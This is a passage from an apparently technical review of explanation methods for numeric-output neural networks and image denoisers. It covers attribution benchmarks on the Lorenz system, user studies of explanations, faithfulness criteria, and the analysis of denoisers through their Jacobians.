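The pixel method changes less, mostly skin texture and wrinkles. The latent method also alters the shape of the face, the teeth and the accessories, and its pictures are easier to interpret. The last row matters most for interpretation because it shows that part of each edit's effect is specific to the explained network. When that network's estimate was within 0.05 of the target, the estimate from a second network with the same architecture but separately trained weights differed from it by 0.18 or more on average. An explanation of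 the network should include such quirks, but a viewer who sees a convincingly older face will probably attribute the whole effect to the visible wrinkles.

The latent method often added glasses when it aged a face. To test whether the age network responds to glasses, Ha and Bender used a separate image editor to add them to unedited portraits. The predicted age rose by about seven years on average, apparently more for men, and by eleven in one case. Because this test intervenes on the input without using the latent method, it gives independent support for the counterfactual. Repainting the same area without glasses would have shown how much of the effect came from the editing. An earring that appeared when the method aged a 20-year-old to 40 may be another cue the network uses, but they did not test it separately.

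A test of this kind is necessary because the diffusion model's edits also reflect its own training data. If older people in its training photographs often wear glasses, it may add glasses to any face it makes older, whether or not the age network uses them to predict age. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises this objection against counterfactuals for classifiers, arguing that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier, what the image model learned about normal pictures, or an accident of the optimisation. The objection applies equally to networks that predict numbers.

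### Do explanations of numbers help people?

All the tests so far compare explanations with networks. They don't test whether seeing an explanation helps people make better use of a predicted number, a question Letzgus and colleagues left to future work. The largest experiments on this question are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model with two or eight inputs. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients.

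The coefficients of a linear regression show exactly how it makes predictions, so an unfaithful explanation cannot be the cause of a poor result. In an experiment with such models, participants who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although following the predictions would have improved their own estimates.

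The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see this coefficient corrected the error less than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment they added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. The disadvantage was also absent from the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

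Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a similar trial with a deep network, in which 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Their average error was 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years when they saw the network's prediction. It was 8.0 when they also saw a heatmap from integrated gradients, and 8.7 when they instead saw a random heatmap that highlighted the background. Neither differed significantly from showing the prediction alone. Participants rated the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the real ones.

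But these heatmaps showed only the absolute size of each attribution, so a participant could not tell whether the eyes raised or lowered the predicted age, or relative to what age. The trial is good evidence against plain heatmaps, but it did not test explanations that gave a sign, a unit and a reference value.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. One group saw no explanation, and another saw SHAP scores, which approximate Shapley values. A third saw a single counterfactual, a changed house that the model would price 50,000 lower, and a fourth saw ranges of feature values that would lower the model's price by the same amount. Only the group shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group shown no explanation,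 and only that group chose to rely on the model significantly more often.

Röber and colleagues call the ranges superior, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. None of the explanations helped participants predict the model's estimate for a new house. Relying on the model more often was useful here because its estimates were usually more accurate than the participants' own. The study did not vary the model's accuracy, so it did not test whether people would also notice a bad model.

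How people read such explanations may be part of the reason. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants thought aloud while they predicted house prices, salaries or energy use from similar cases and the adjustments between them. One person objected that the model gave too much weight to a degree for someone with 25 years of work experience. Another checked only that each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then accepted the final figure. This check would miss an adjustment with the right sign but the wrong size.

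## Checking explanations against known equations: a network that forecasts the Lorenz system

Few of the studies so far could check an attribution against a known correct answer. When inputs interact, there are several defensible ways to divide the output among them, and the network's weights don't determine which one to use.

The deletion test is also inconclusive. It can show that one method ranks the inputs better than another, but even the better ranking may be far from the best possible one, as Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes point out in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021).

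Higgs and colleagues get around part of this problem by choosing a task with a known formula. Their network forecasts the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that meteorologists have used since 1963 as the standard small example of chaos:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z$$

with $\sigma=10$, $\rho=28$ and $\beta=8/3$. The equations are a drastic simplification of convection in a fluid heated from below. Their solution never settles down or repeats itself. It circles one wing of a butterfly-shaped set, the *attractor*, for a while and then crosses to the other. On a wing, states that start close together mostly stay together. Near the crossing, where $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, a tiny difference can decide which wing comes next.

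The network takes the three Lorenz variables and predicts their values 0.25 time units later, an interval that a conventional solver covers in 25 steps. It has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units. On test data its $R^2$ is 0.9999, so its mean squared error is 0.01 percent of the variance.

### Three references from the equations

Because the equations are known, so are the derivatives of a perfect forecast. One differentiates the right-hand sides to get the matrix

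$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-\sigma&\sigma&0\\ \rho-z&-1&-x\\ y&x&-\beta\end{pmatrix}$$

and then follows a small disturbance along the true trajectory by solving $dM/dt=A\,M$, starting from the identity matrix. After 0.25 time units, $M$ is the Jacobian of the true forecast. Meteorologists call this calculation the tangent-linear model. Its transpose, the adjoint, lets them trace a forecast error back to the initial conditions.

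Higgs and colleagues put $M$ into the formulas of existing attribution methods, in place of the network's own derivatives. This gives three references:

- The **plain** reference is $M_{ij}$ itself, the counterpart of the network's gradient.
- The **state-weighted** reference is $x_j M_{ij}$, the counterpart of gradient times input and of LRP.
- The **path-integrated** reference averages $M_{ij}$ along a line from a baseline and multiplies it by the distance $x_j-x'_j$. It is the counterpart of integrated gradients and Shapley values.

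The three references can differ widely, as they do for the state $(0, 0, 20)$, which lies between the wings. The equations take this state to $(0, 0, 10.3)$. The table gives the three references for two of the outputs, using the attractor's mean state, about $(0, 0, 23.5)$, as the baseline.

| Reference | Forecast of $y$: credit to $x$, $y$, $z$ | Forecast of $z$: credit to $x$, $y$, $z$ |
|---|---|---|
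| Plain | 2.7, 4.1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.51 |
| State-weighted | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10.3 |
| Path-integrated | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −1.8 |

Under the plain reference, $y$ is the most important input here because an error of 0.1 in its starting value grows to about 0.4. The other two references assign nothing to $y$ because its value is zero. For the forecast of $z$, the state-weighted reference accounts for the whole 10.3, and the path-integrated one accounts for the difference between 10.3 and the 12.1 that would follow from the mean state. All of these numbers are correct, but a forecaster would use the first row to decide where to place an extra thermometer and the last to explain an unusual forecast.

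### How the methods compared

Higgs and colleagues applied seven methods to the network at 500 points on the attractor: the gradient, gradient times input, three LRP rules, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. With three inputs and three outputs, each method produced 4,500 scores. They compared these with each reference in four ways:

- *Sign agreement* is the share of scores with the right sign, leaving out the quarter of entries where the reference is smallest.
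- *Dominant-variable accuracy* is how often the method picks the right top input. Guessing would achieve one in three.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of the three inputs at each point.
- *Magnitude correlation* compares the absolute sizes of all the scores at once.

The methods fell into three families, and each family scored highest against the reference built for it. Magnitude correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was the α1β0 rule of LRP, which passes on only positive contributions. On the same network, gradient times input correlated at 0.95 with the other two LRP rules but only 0.68 with this one.

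Sign agreement separated the families less, with 0.90 to 1.00 for a match and 0.65 to 0.76 for a mismatch. Higgs and colleagues attribute the high mismatched scores to the equations, which they say fix the sign of each derivative. This can't be the whole reason, since multiplying by the state reverses the sign whenever the state variable is negative, as $x$ and $y$ are on one wing of the attractor. With unscaled inputs, the plain and state-weighted references should always agree in sign for $z$, which stays positive, and half the time for $x$ and $y$, an average of about two-thirds. We can therefore conclude little from a mismatched score of 0.65 to 0.76.

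The high matched scores are mostly evidence that the network is accurate, rather than that the methods explain it well. Integrated gradients and its reference use the same formula, one with the network's derivatives and the other with the true ones. If the two disagree, the network's derivatives are wrong. The comparison therefore can't show that integrated gradients is a better explanation than the gradient, only that integrated gradients and the gradient should not be used interchangeably.

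The choice of baseline can make a method's results resemble those of another family of methods. When Higgs and colleagues computed Shapley values with nearby real states as the baseline instead of the mean state, the map of important inputs looked more like the gradient's. They also found that summing absolute scores over the three outputs hid that $y$ gets most of its Shapley credit through the forecast of $z$.

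### Accurate forecasts with the wrong derivatives

A network can forecast well and still respond wrongly to a change in its input. Suppose two thermometers always show the same value in the training data. A network that copies the first and one that copies the second make identical forecasts, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The training loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for both networks. The Lorenz attractor poses a similar problem because its wings are almost flat sheets, and the data vary very little in the direction perpendicular to each sheet.

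Higgs and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing each method's scores with its reference at every point. They related the disagreement to the ratio between the strongest and weakest stretching in the true Jacobian. This ratio is about 500 at the state in the table above. For six of the seven methods, disagreement fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast errors tended to rise with the ratio, but only weakly (correlation 0.23). So the explanations were least physical on the stable wings, where the forecasts were generally best.

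They interpret low error on a wing as weak evidence of learned dynamics. Small differences don't grow there, so a network could learn any of many wrong sets of derivatives and still forecast accurately. In the crossing region, differences grow quickly and any model makes larger errors, but a network has to get the main direction of growth right to forecast at all.

However, part of the pattern may come from the measure, which compares the directions of two matrices and ignores their overall size. An error of 0.2 in every derivative hardly changes the direction of a matrix whose largest entry is 4, but it changes the direction a great deal when the entries are below 1. The warning about forecast skill still holds, but the further claim that the network has learned the dynamics best in the crossing region is less certain.

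The Lorenz system is about as favourable a test case as one can find, because it has only three variables and its equations are known exactly. Tangent-linear models of the real atmosphere are approximations with their own errors, and many applications have no tangent-linear model at all. Higgs and colleagues tested one network at one lead time and leave open whether operational models show the same gap.

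*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to a much larger system, the two-dimensional convection problem that Lorenz simplified. Four networks trained on the same simulations of temperature and flow all kept their average error below about 12 percent over 100 steps. The scalar target was the mean temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead, and an adjoint of the simulation gave its correct sensitivities.

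| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of its sensitivities | Similarity of pattern (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

On average, the gradient maps of three of the four networks had a relative error above 1, which is the error of a map with zero sensitivity everywhere. The second-best forecaster's map was no more accurate than the worst forecaster's. Chen and colleagues then perturbed the inputs and found that each network responded much as its gradient predicted. The Swin Transformer's gradient map is therefore faithful to the network, even though it describes convection poorly.

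Wrong derivatives can also ruin a longer forecast. In *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026), a network trained only on single steps of Lorenz trajectories left the attractor, and $x$ and $y$ reached about 1,000, whereas they stay below 30 on the true attractor. The paper's remedy is to train on derivatives as well as states. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko (2026) instead trained the network to reproduce how small neighbourhoods of states stretch and shrink. This made its Jacobians much more accurate and kept its long-run statistics competitive.

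### A benchmark with known contributions

Mamalakis and colleagues had earlier obtained correct answers in a different way, by inventing the function that the network had to learn. The inputs imitate sea-surface temperatures at 458 points around the globe, given as departures from normal, with the same correlations between places as in real observations. The output is a sum with one term per point:

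$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each $C_i$ is a random line that passes through zero and has several bends. With normal temperatures as the baseline, the contribution of point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$ by definition. A network with six hidden layers, trained on a million generated examples, reached an $R^2$ slightly above 0.99, compared with 0.65 for a linear regression.

They then measured how well each method's map correlated with the true contributions on 100,000 test examples. The average correlation was almost zero for the gradient and about 0.8 for gradient times input, integrated gradients, the basic LRP rule and *occlusion*, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the change in output. In one example with a positive prediction, the α1β0 rule gave positive credit to the whole Atlantic, even though it had lowered the output.

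For a sum of separate terms, integrated gradients and occlusion both return exactly $C_i(x_i)$. If the network had learned $F$ perfectly, their correlation would have been 1, so the shortfall comes from the network, even though it is 99 percent accurate. This is probably because neighbouring sea temperatures rise and fall together, so the network can rely more on one point and less on the next without making its predictions worse, as with the two thermometers.

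The separate terms are also the benchmark's main limitation, because attribution methods disagree mostly about inputs that interact, and none of the inputs here do. The Lorenz equations have far fewer inputs, but they cover this harder case because they contain the products $xz$ and $xy$.

### Tests that need no correct answer

Most networks have neither known equations nor known contributions, so researchers perturb the input and observe the output instead. In *BEExAI*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) adapted such tests to networks that predict numbers. Much like Bin Zaqy and Bent, they used absolute attributions and absolute changes in the output. On a dataset of diamond prices, ranking by signed attributions had put the inputs with large negative contributions last, which made the resulting curve steep, then flat, then steep again.

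Measuring absolute changes is necessary, but it can give a worse ranking a higher score. For example, a forecast might be 2 degrees above normal because wind adds 5 degrees, cloud subtracts 4 and humidity adds 1. Removing these in order of absolute size moves the forecast 5, then 1, then 2 degrees away from its original value, because removing the cloud undoes most of the effect of removing the wind. Removing wind, then humidity, then cloud moves it 5, 6 and 2 degrees away, which scores higher even though it leaves the second-largest effect, cloud, until last.

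Infidelity, introduced in the first section, avoids this because it checks the predicted change itself, sign included. In the definition of Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random perturbation and $\phi$ holds the attributions per unit of input. Yeh and colleagues prove that the choice of perturbations decides which method wins. The last column of the table applies their results to the sorting network from the first section, with readings of 3 and 1 and the higher one as the target.

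| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity | Scores for the two readings |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny change to one input | Gradient | slopes of 1 and 0 |
| Removing one input | Occlusion | 2 and 0 |
| Removing groups of inputs, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| Removing all inputs together | Any attribution that satisfies conservation | any pair that sums to 3 |

The families from the Lorenz study thus also appear in the test. This may explain why two metrics ranked the methods differently for the diamond prices. Shapley values were the best of six methods on *faithfulness correlation*, which compares the summed attributions of a removed group with the change in output. They scored 0.88, against 0.30 for the gradient. On infidelity the gradient came first, with 0.098 against 0.102 for Shapley values, but this gap was no larger than the variation between runs.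 Across all the datasets in the benchmark, the gradient ranked first on infidelity for 45 percent of the neural networks. The theory predicts this if the perturbations were small.

Some testers also check robustness, meaning that an explanation should change little when the input changes little. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes would get a perfect score on this check. The requirement can also be wrong for a chaotic system. Near the crossing of the Lorenz attractor, the true sensitivities change rapidly, so a correct explanation must change rapidly too.

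### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight criteria in a common form. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They then built a model with four inputs and an output of 20 for which three of the criteria each rank a different explanation highest.

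| Attributions | Infidelity, removing one input (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two inputs remain (lower is better) | Output lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first row gives exactly the change from removing each input alone. But the two inputs ranked highest in that row produce an output of only 1 by themselves, because the first input has its effect only when the others are present. The first criterion therefore suits an engineer who wants to know what a single faulty sensor would do, while the second suits one who wants to run the model with only two sensors.

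Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria measure different quantities, so they can't be ranked as more or less accurate measures of the same one. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims about the model, which has to be decided based on its intended use. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either factor in the combination would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either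 listed reason. If the record of heavy credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Their analysis covers scores where a higher value means more support for the decision, such as the risk score here. A higher forecast value doesn't mean more support for a decision, so the person testing an explanation must also decide which changes count. For a frost warning, an input could count as important if removing it raises the forecast above 0°C, and any further warming would be irrelevant.

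## Reading an image denoiser as a filter that adapts to its input

An image denoiser estimates a clean photograph from one corrupted by random noise. In the standard setup, the noisy image is $y=x+n$, where $x$ is the clean image and $n$ is Gaussian noise, independent at each pixel, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so $\sigma=10$ is light grain and $\sigma=90$ is severe. Engineers train the network by adding noise to clean photographs and minimising the squared error of its estimates.

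Some networks in the previous section forecast well with the wrong derivatives, because their training data hardly varied in some directions. Noise varies a denoiser's input in every direction, so its derivatives are less likely to be wrong for this reason. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) showed that the output of a ReLU denoiser without additive constants equals its Jacobian at the input image multiplied by that image.

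### Why the Jacobian accounts for the entire output

For any particular image, let $R_k$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU in layer $k$ that passes its value on and a 0 for every ReLU that outputs zero. The network then reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications:

$$f(y)=W_L R_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots R_1W_1\,y=A_y\,y$$

A small enough change in $y$ switches no ReLU on or off, so $A_y$ is also the Jacobian at $y$. Row $i$ of this matrix contains the weights that produce output pixel $i$:

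$$f(y)_i=\sum_j A_y(i,j)\,y_j$$

Each output pixel is therefore exactly a weighted sum of the input pixels, and the weights form a filter. These weights depend on the image, so different images can get different filters.

A network with two pixels shows how this works. Its weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.5&-0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first hidden unit computes the sum of the pixels and the second computes their difference. For the input (3, 1), the hidden values are 4 and 2, both ReLUs pass them on, and the output is (2.5, 1.5). For the input (1, 3), the difference is −2, so the second ReLU outputs zero and the network's output is (2, 2). The two matrices are

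$$A_{(3,1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{(1,3)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

One set of weights thus applies two filters. The first halves the contrast between the pixels, and the second removes it.

Now add a constant of −1 to the second hidden unit, so that it computes $(y_1-y_2-1)^+$. At (3, 1) the output becomes (2.25, 1.75). The Jacobian is the same as before, and multiplying it by the input still gives (2.5, 1.5), so the filter no longer explains the output. The missing part, (−0.25, 0.25), is what Mohan and colleagues call the *net bias*, $b_y$ in

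$$f(y)=A_y\,y+b_y.$$

The constant also makes the choice of filter depend on the overall contrast. If every pixel is a quarter as bright, the input is (0.75, 0.25) and the difference no longer exceeds 1, so the network averages the pixels completely. Without the constant, an image a quarter as bright always produces an output a quarter as bright, a property called scale equivariance.

### Noise levels outside the training range

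The constant in the example works as a threshold, since the network treats any difference below 1 as noise. Such a threshold can be right for the amount of noise in the training data and wrong for any other amount. This fits what Mohan and colleagues measured in ordinary denoisers, where the net bias was small within the training range. When they trained only on noise up to $\sigma=30$ or $\sigma=55$ and tested above that, the net bias grew sharply and the denoising failed.

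They then removed every additive constant, or bias, from four kinds of convolutional network, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. In one test, they trained a 20-layer network with and without biases on noise levels between 0 and 10, then tested both versions at 90. The original version performed badly, while the bias-free version cleaned the image about as well as the best denoisers of the time. Bias-free networks also worked on noise drawn from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one. Removing the biases did not help with unfamiliar amounts of blur.

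Removing the constants reduces accuracy only slightly. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, found that doing so in a different design affected denoising very little. Designing a network to be interpretable often restricts what it can compute, but here the restriction also made the network more robust.

### Filters that follow edges

Mohan and colleagues reshaped rows of $A_y$ into images to see the filters. In a uniform part of the photograph, the weights spread over a wide neighbourhood, because averaging many similar pixels cancels the noise. Near an edge, they stay on one side, which keeps the edge sharp. At higher noise levels, the filters widen but still follow the boundaries between regions. In the examples shown, the weights sum to one, though some are negative.

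Engineers had already designed filters with these properties by hand, and the older Wiener filter also averages over larger areas as noise increases, though it treats every part of the image the same way. The networks learned adaptive filters from data alone. The algebra guarantees that the weights are the ones the network effectively applies, but the claim that they follow edges is a visual judgement based on a few pixels in a few photographs.

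### Denoising as projection

The whole matrix can be summarised with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a set of input directions $V_i$, output directions $U_i$ and non-negative gains $s_i$:

$$f(y)=\sum_i s_i\,(V_i^\top y)\,U_i$$

The network measures how much of each pattern $V_i$ the image contains, multiplies that amount by the gain $s_i$, and outputs the pattern $U_i$ at the resulting strength. In the two-pixel network, the patterns are "both pixels equally bright" and "one brighter than the other". The first always has a gain of 1, and the second has a gain of 0.5 or 0, depending on the image.

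For ten photographs of 40 by 40 pixels, with noise of $\sigma=50$, Mohan and colleagues found that most of the 1,600 gains were close to zero. Where the gains were larger, the input and output patterns were nearly the same and resembled features of the clean image. The network was therefore approximately projecting each noisy image onto a small subspace that contained nearly all of the clean image.

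They define the effective dimension of the subspace as $d=\sum_i s_i^2$. It measures how much noise gets through, because the network turns noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel into a total squared error of about $\sigma^2 d$. For the two-pixel network, $d$ is 1.25 for the first filter and 1 for the second. In the real networks, $d$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The subspaces were also nested, with those for low noise containing more than 95 percent of the directions used at higher noise. As the noise increases, the network discards fine detail and keeps coarser patterns.

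We can test this analysis against the network's errors. With a fixed subspace, doubling $\sigma$ would quadruple the squared error, but if $d$ halves at the same time, the squared error only doubles. The measured errors matched the smaller increase, even far outside the training range. This is better evidence than the filter pictures because measuring the errors only requires comparing outputs with clean images, not interpreting the Jacobian.

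### Shrinkage in a basis that fits the image

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, asked why networks choose these particular patterns. They treat the Jacobian as symmetric, which is approximately true, so that input and output patterns coincide:

$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\big(e_k(y)^\top y\big)\,e_k(y)$$

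The patterns $e_k$ form a basis, a set of perpendicular directions that together can describe any image. The network multiplies each component by a factor $\lambda_k$, usually between 0 and 1, which they call shrinkage. If the clean image's component along a fixed direction has size $c$, the factor with the smallest expected error is

$$\lambda=\frac{c^2}{c^2+\sigma^2}.$$

A component twice as large as the noise should keep 80 percent of its size, and a component half as large as the noise should keep 20 percent. Shrinkage therefore works best in a basis that concentrates the image in a few large components.

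Training puts direct pressure on these factors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues use a known identity for the expected squared error of a denoiser on images with $D$ pixels:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert x-f(y)\rVert^2=\mathbb E\Big[\lVert y-f(y)\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\sum_k\lambda_k(y)-\sigma^2D\Big]$$

The first term is smaller when the output stays close to the noisy image, and the second grows with each direction that the network keeps. Unlike in the Lorenz study, the derivatives appear in the expected loss itself.

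In a network trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the patterns with large factors were waves that ran along contours and across smooth regions. Patterns with smaller factors had higher frequencies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns a *geometry-adaptive harmonic basis*. They trained denoisers on artificial images for which mathematicians know the best achievable result, to find out whether the basis reflects the data or a bias of the network.

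The networks nearly matched the best possible rate on images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which a basis of this kind is close to optimal. At that rate, the squared error for images of smoothness $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ as the noise decreases. For $\alpha=1$ it is proportional to $\sigma$, the same rate that Mohan and colleagues found for photographs.

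Other kinds of images call for a different basis, and there the networks did worse.

| Training images | What an ideal denoiser does at low noise | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Disks of varying position, size and brightness | keeps 5 directions | kept these and added waves along the contour and in the background |
| One face at varying brightness | keeps 1 direction | kept it and added waves |
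| Sine waves of varying phase and strength | keeps 2 directions | kept additional waves |
| Faces with their pixels shuffled in a fixed order | matches its performance on ordinary faces | performed much worse than on ordinary faces |

The extra waves let noise through, so they must come from the architecture or the training procedure. The shuffled faces support the same conclusion. Shuffling keeps all the information in the originals but separates pixels that were neighbours, and a convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

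A transformer denoiser can work on new images without a harmonic basis. Its attention layers use the input to compute how much each position should draw on every other. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports wave patterns in a convolutional denoiser but only sparse, irregular patterns in a transformer. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had the smaller gap between training and test performance. Its attention became more local as the training set grew, and forcing the first six layers to attend only to nearby positions narrowed the gap further. Harmonic bases therefore describe a family of convolutional denoisers but don't explain in general why denoisers work on new images.

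"Shrinkage" is also slightly misleading, because a denoiser can amplify some patterns. Thiry and Guth built a denoiser whose Jacobian is exactly symmetric, and its three largest factors for one image were 2.71, 2.16 and 2.03. Even an ideal denoiser sometimes has to amplify. If a clean pixel is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and its noisy value is close to 0, a small change in the noisy value shifts the odds enough to change the best estimate by more than the input changed. With $\sigma=0.5$, the factor at zero is 4.

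### From denoising to generating images

Diffusion models generate pictures by denoising repeatedly, so an explanation of the denoiser is also relevant to them. The link is an identity for the ideal denoiser, the one that outputs the average of all clean images that could lie behind $y$, weighted by their probability:

$$f^\star(y)=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of noisy images. The difference between the denoised and the noisy image therefore points towards more probable images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from pure noise, moves 1 percent of the way towards the denoised version, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats these two steps until little noise remains. Text-to-image models also feed a written prompt to the denoiser at every step.

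Such a model could only be reproducing its training images. To test this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues split a collection of face photographs into two sets with no shared or nearly identical images, trained one network on each, and had both generate images from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, the results were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled no image in either set.

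At that size, the networks had learned almost the same function from different photographs, so an explanation of one should largely hold for the other, unlike with the two age networks in an earlier section. But the match is imperfect, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one starting point from which the two networks' outputs diverge midway and end as different faces.

The Jacobian can also reveal differences between models whose denoising errors are indistinguishable. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared three such diffusion transformers. Models that generated better images had Jacobians with larger leading eigenvalues, which correspond to the factors $\lambda_k$. Three models are too few to establish a rule, so the researchers also changed the training to increase the response along the leading eigenvectors. This improved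 image quality, and also suppressing the response to irrelevant noise improved it further.

### Transformers and filters that sum to one

Removing additive constants does not make a transformer scale equivariant, because standard attention and normalisation layers don't preserve scale. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, get around this by leaving the network alone and changing what goes in and out. They subtract the image's mean brightness $\mu$, divide by its standard deviation $s$, run any network $g$, and undo both steps:

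$$f(y)=s\;g\!\left(\frac{y-\mu\mathbf 1}{s}\right)+\mu\mathbf 1$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is an image in which every pixel equals 1. The result is *normalization equivariant*, meaning that a change in contrast or overall brightness passes straight through:

$$f(ay+b\mathbf 1)=a\,f(y)+b\mathbf 1\qquad\text{for } a>0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$, at $a=1$ and $b=0$, gives $J(y)\,y=f(y)$. Differentiating with respect to $b$ gives $J(y)\,\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1$. Each output pixel is again a weighted sum of input pixels, and the weights now always sum to one. An earlier design by Herbreteau and colleagues achieved this by constraining every layer, which ruled out standard attention and made training about 1.6 times slower. Saied and Fleuret prove that their wrapper can represent every normalization-equivariant function, so it is no less expressive than the earlier design.

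When SwinIR, a transformer for image restoration, was trained at $\sigma=10$ and tested at $\sigma=90$, its performance degraded severely without the wrapper but stayed stable with it. The wrapper made little difference at noise levels seen in training. It changed a convolutional network's accuracy from 34.92 to 34.77 decibels at $\sigma=10$ and from 27.17 to 27.22 at $\sigma=50$. Higher is better, and a 10-decibel increase means a tenfold reduction in squared error.

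Their analysis also suggests why these networks cope with unfamiliar noise, a question that Mohan and colleagues had left partly open. After normalisation, the amount of noise matters only relative to the contrast in the image, so a flat patch with light noise looks much like a textured patch with heavy noise. Saied and Fleuret estimate that training at $\sigma=10$ covers the difficulty of 88 percent of patches at $\sigma=50$, while training at $\sigma=50$ covers only 19 percent of patches at $\sigma=10$. This is consistent with the networks generalising better to noise above the training level than to noise below it.

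This matters for image generation, which uses a denoiser at many noise levels. In a test of filling in missing pixels that started at about 25 times the training noise, the wrapped denoiser reached 23.87 decibels and the ordinary one reached 6.08. *Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same property to diffusion models trained only on noisy measurements.

The sum of the weights can also reveal copied training data. When a denoiser averages $N$ similar pixels, each weight is $1/N$, so the weights sum to one. When it has memorised part of an image, it outputs the stored values largely regardless of its input, so the sum falls towards zero. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, tested this on a diffusion transformer after pasting a watermark into 10 percent of its 70,000 training images, so they knew what copied content to look for. The median sum was 0.97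 in newly generated images and 0.48 inside reproduced watermarks.

On images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with partly copied content, the overlap between the regions that the method marked and the correct ones was 0.969, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier method scored 0.900 and needed a second run of the model for comparison. But Mahajan and colleagues' method works only at intermediate noise levels. Because plain studio backgrounds can also have low sums, the team first checks whether an image contains any copied content. Their method would probably fail on a wrapped network, whose weights sum to one regardless of what the network has memorised.

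### How the network chooses its filter

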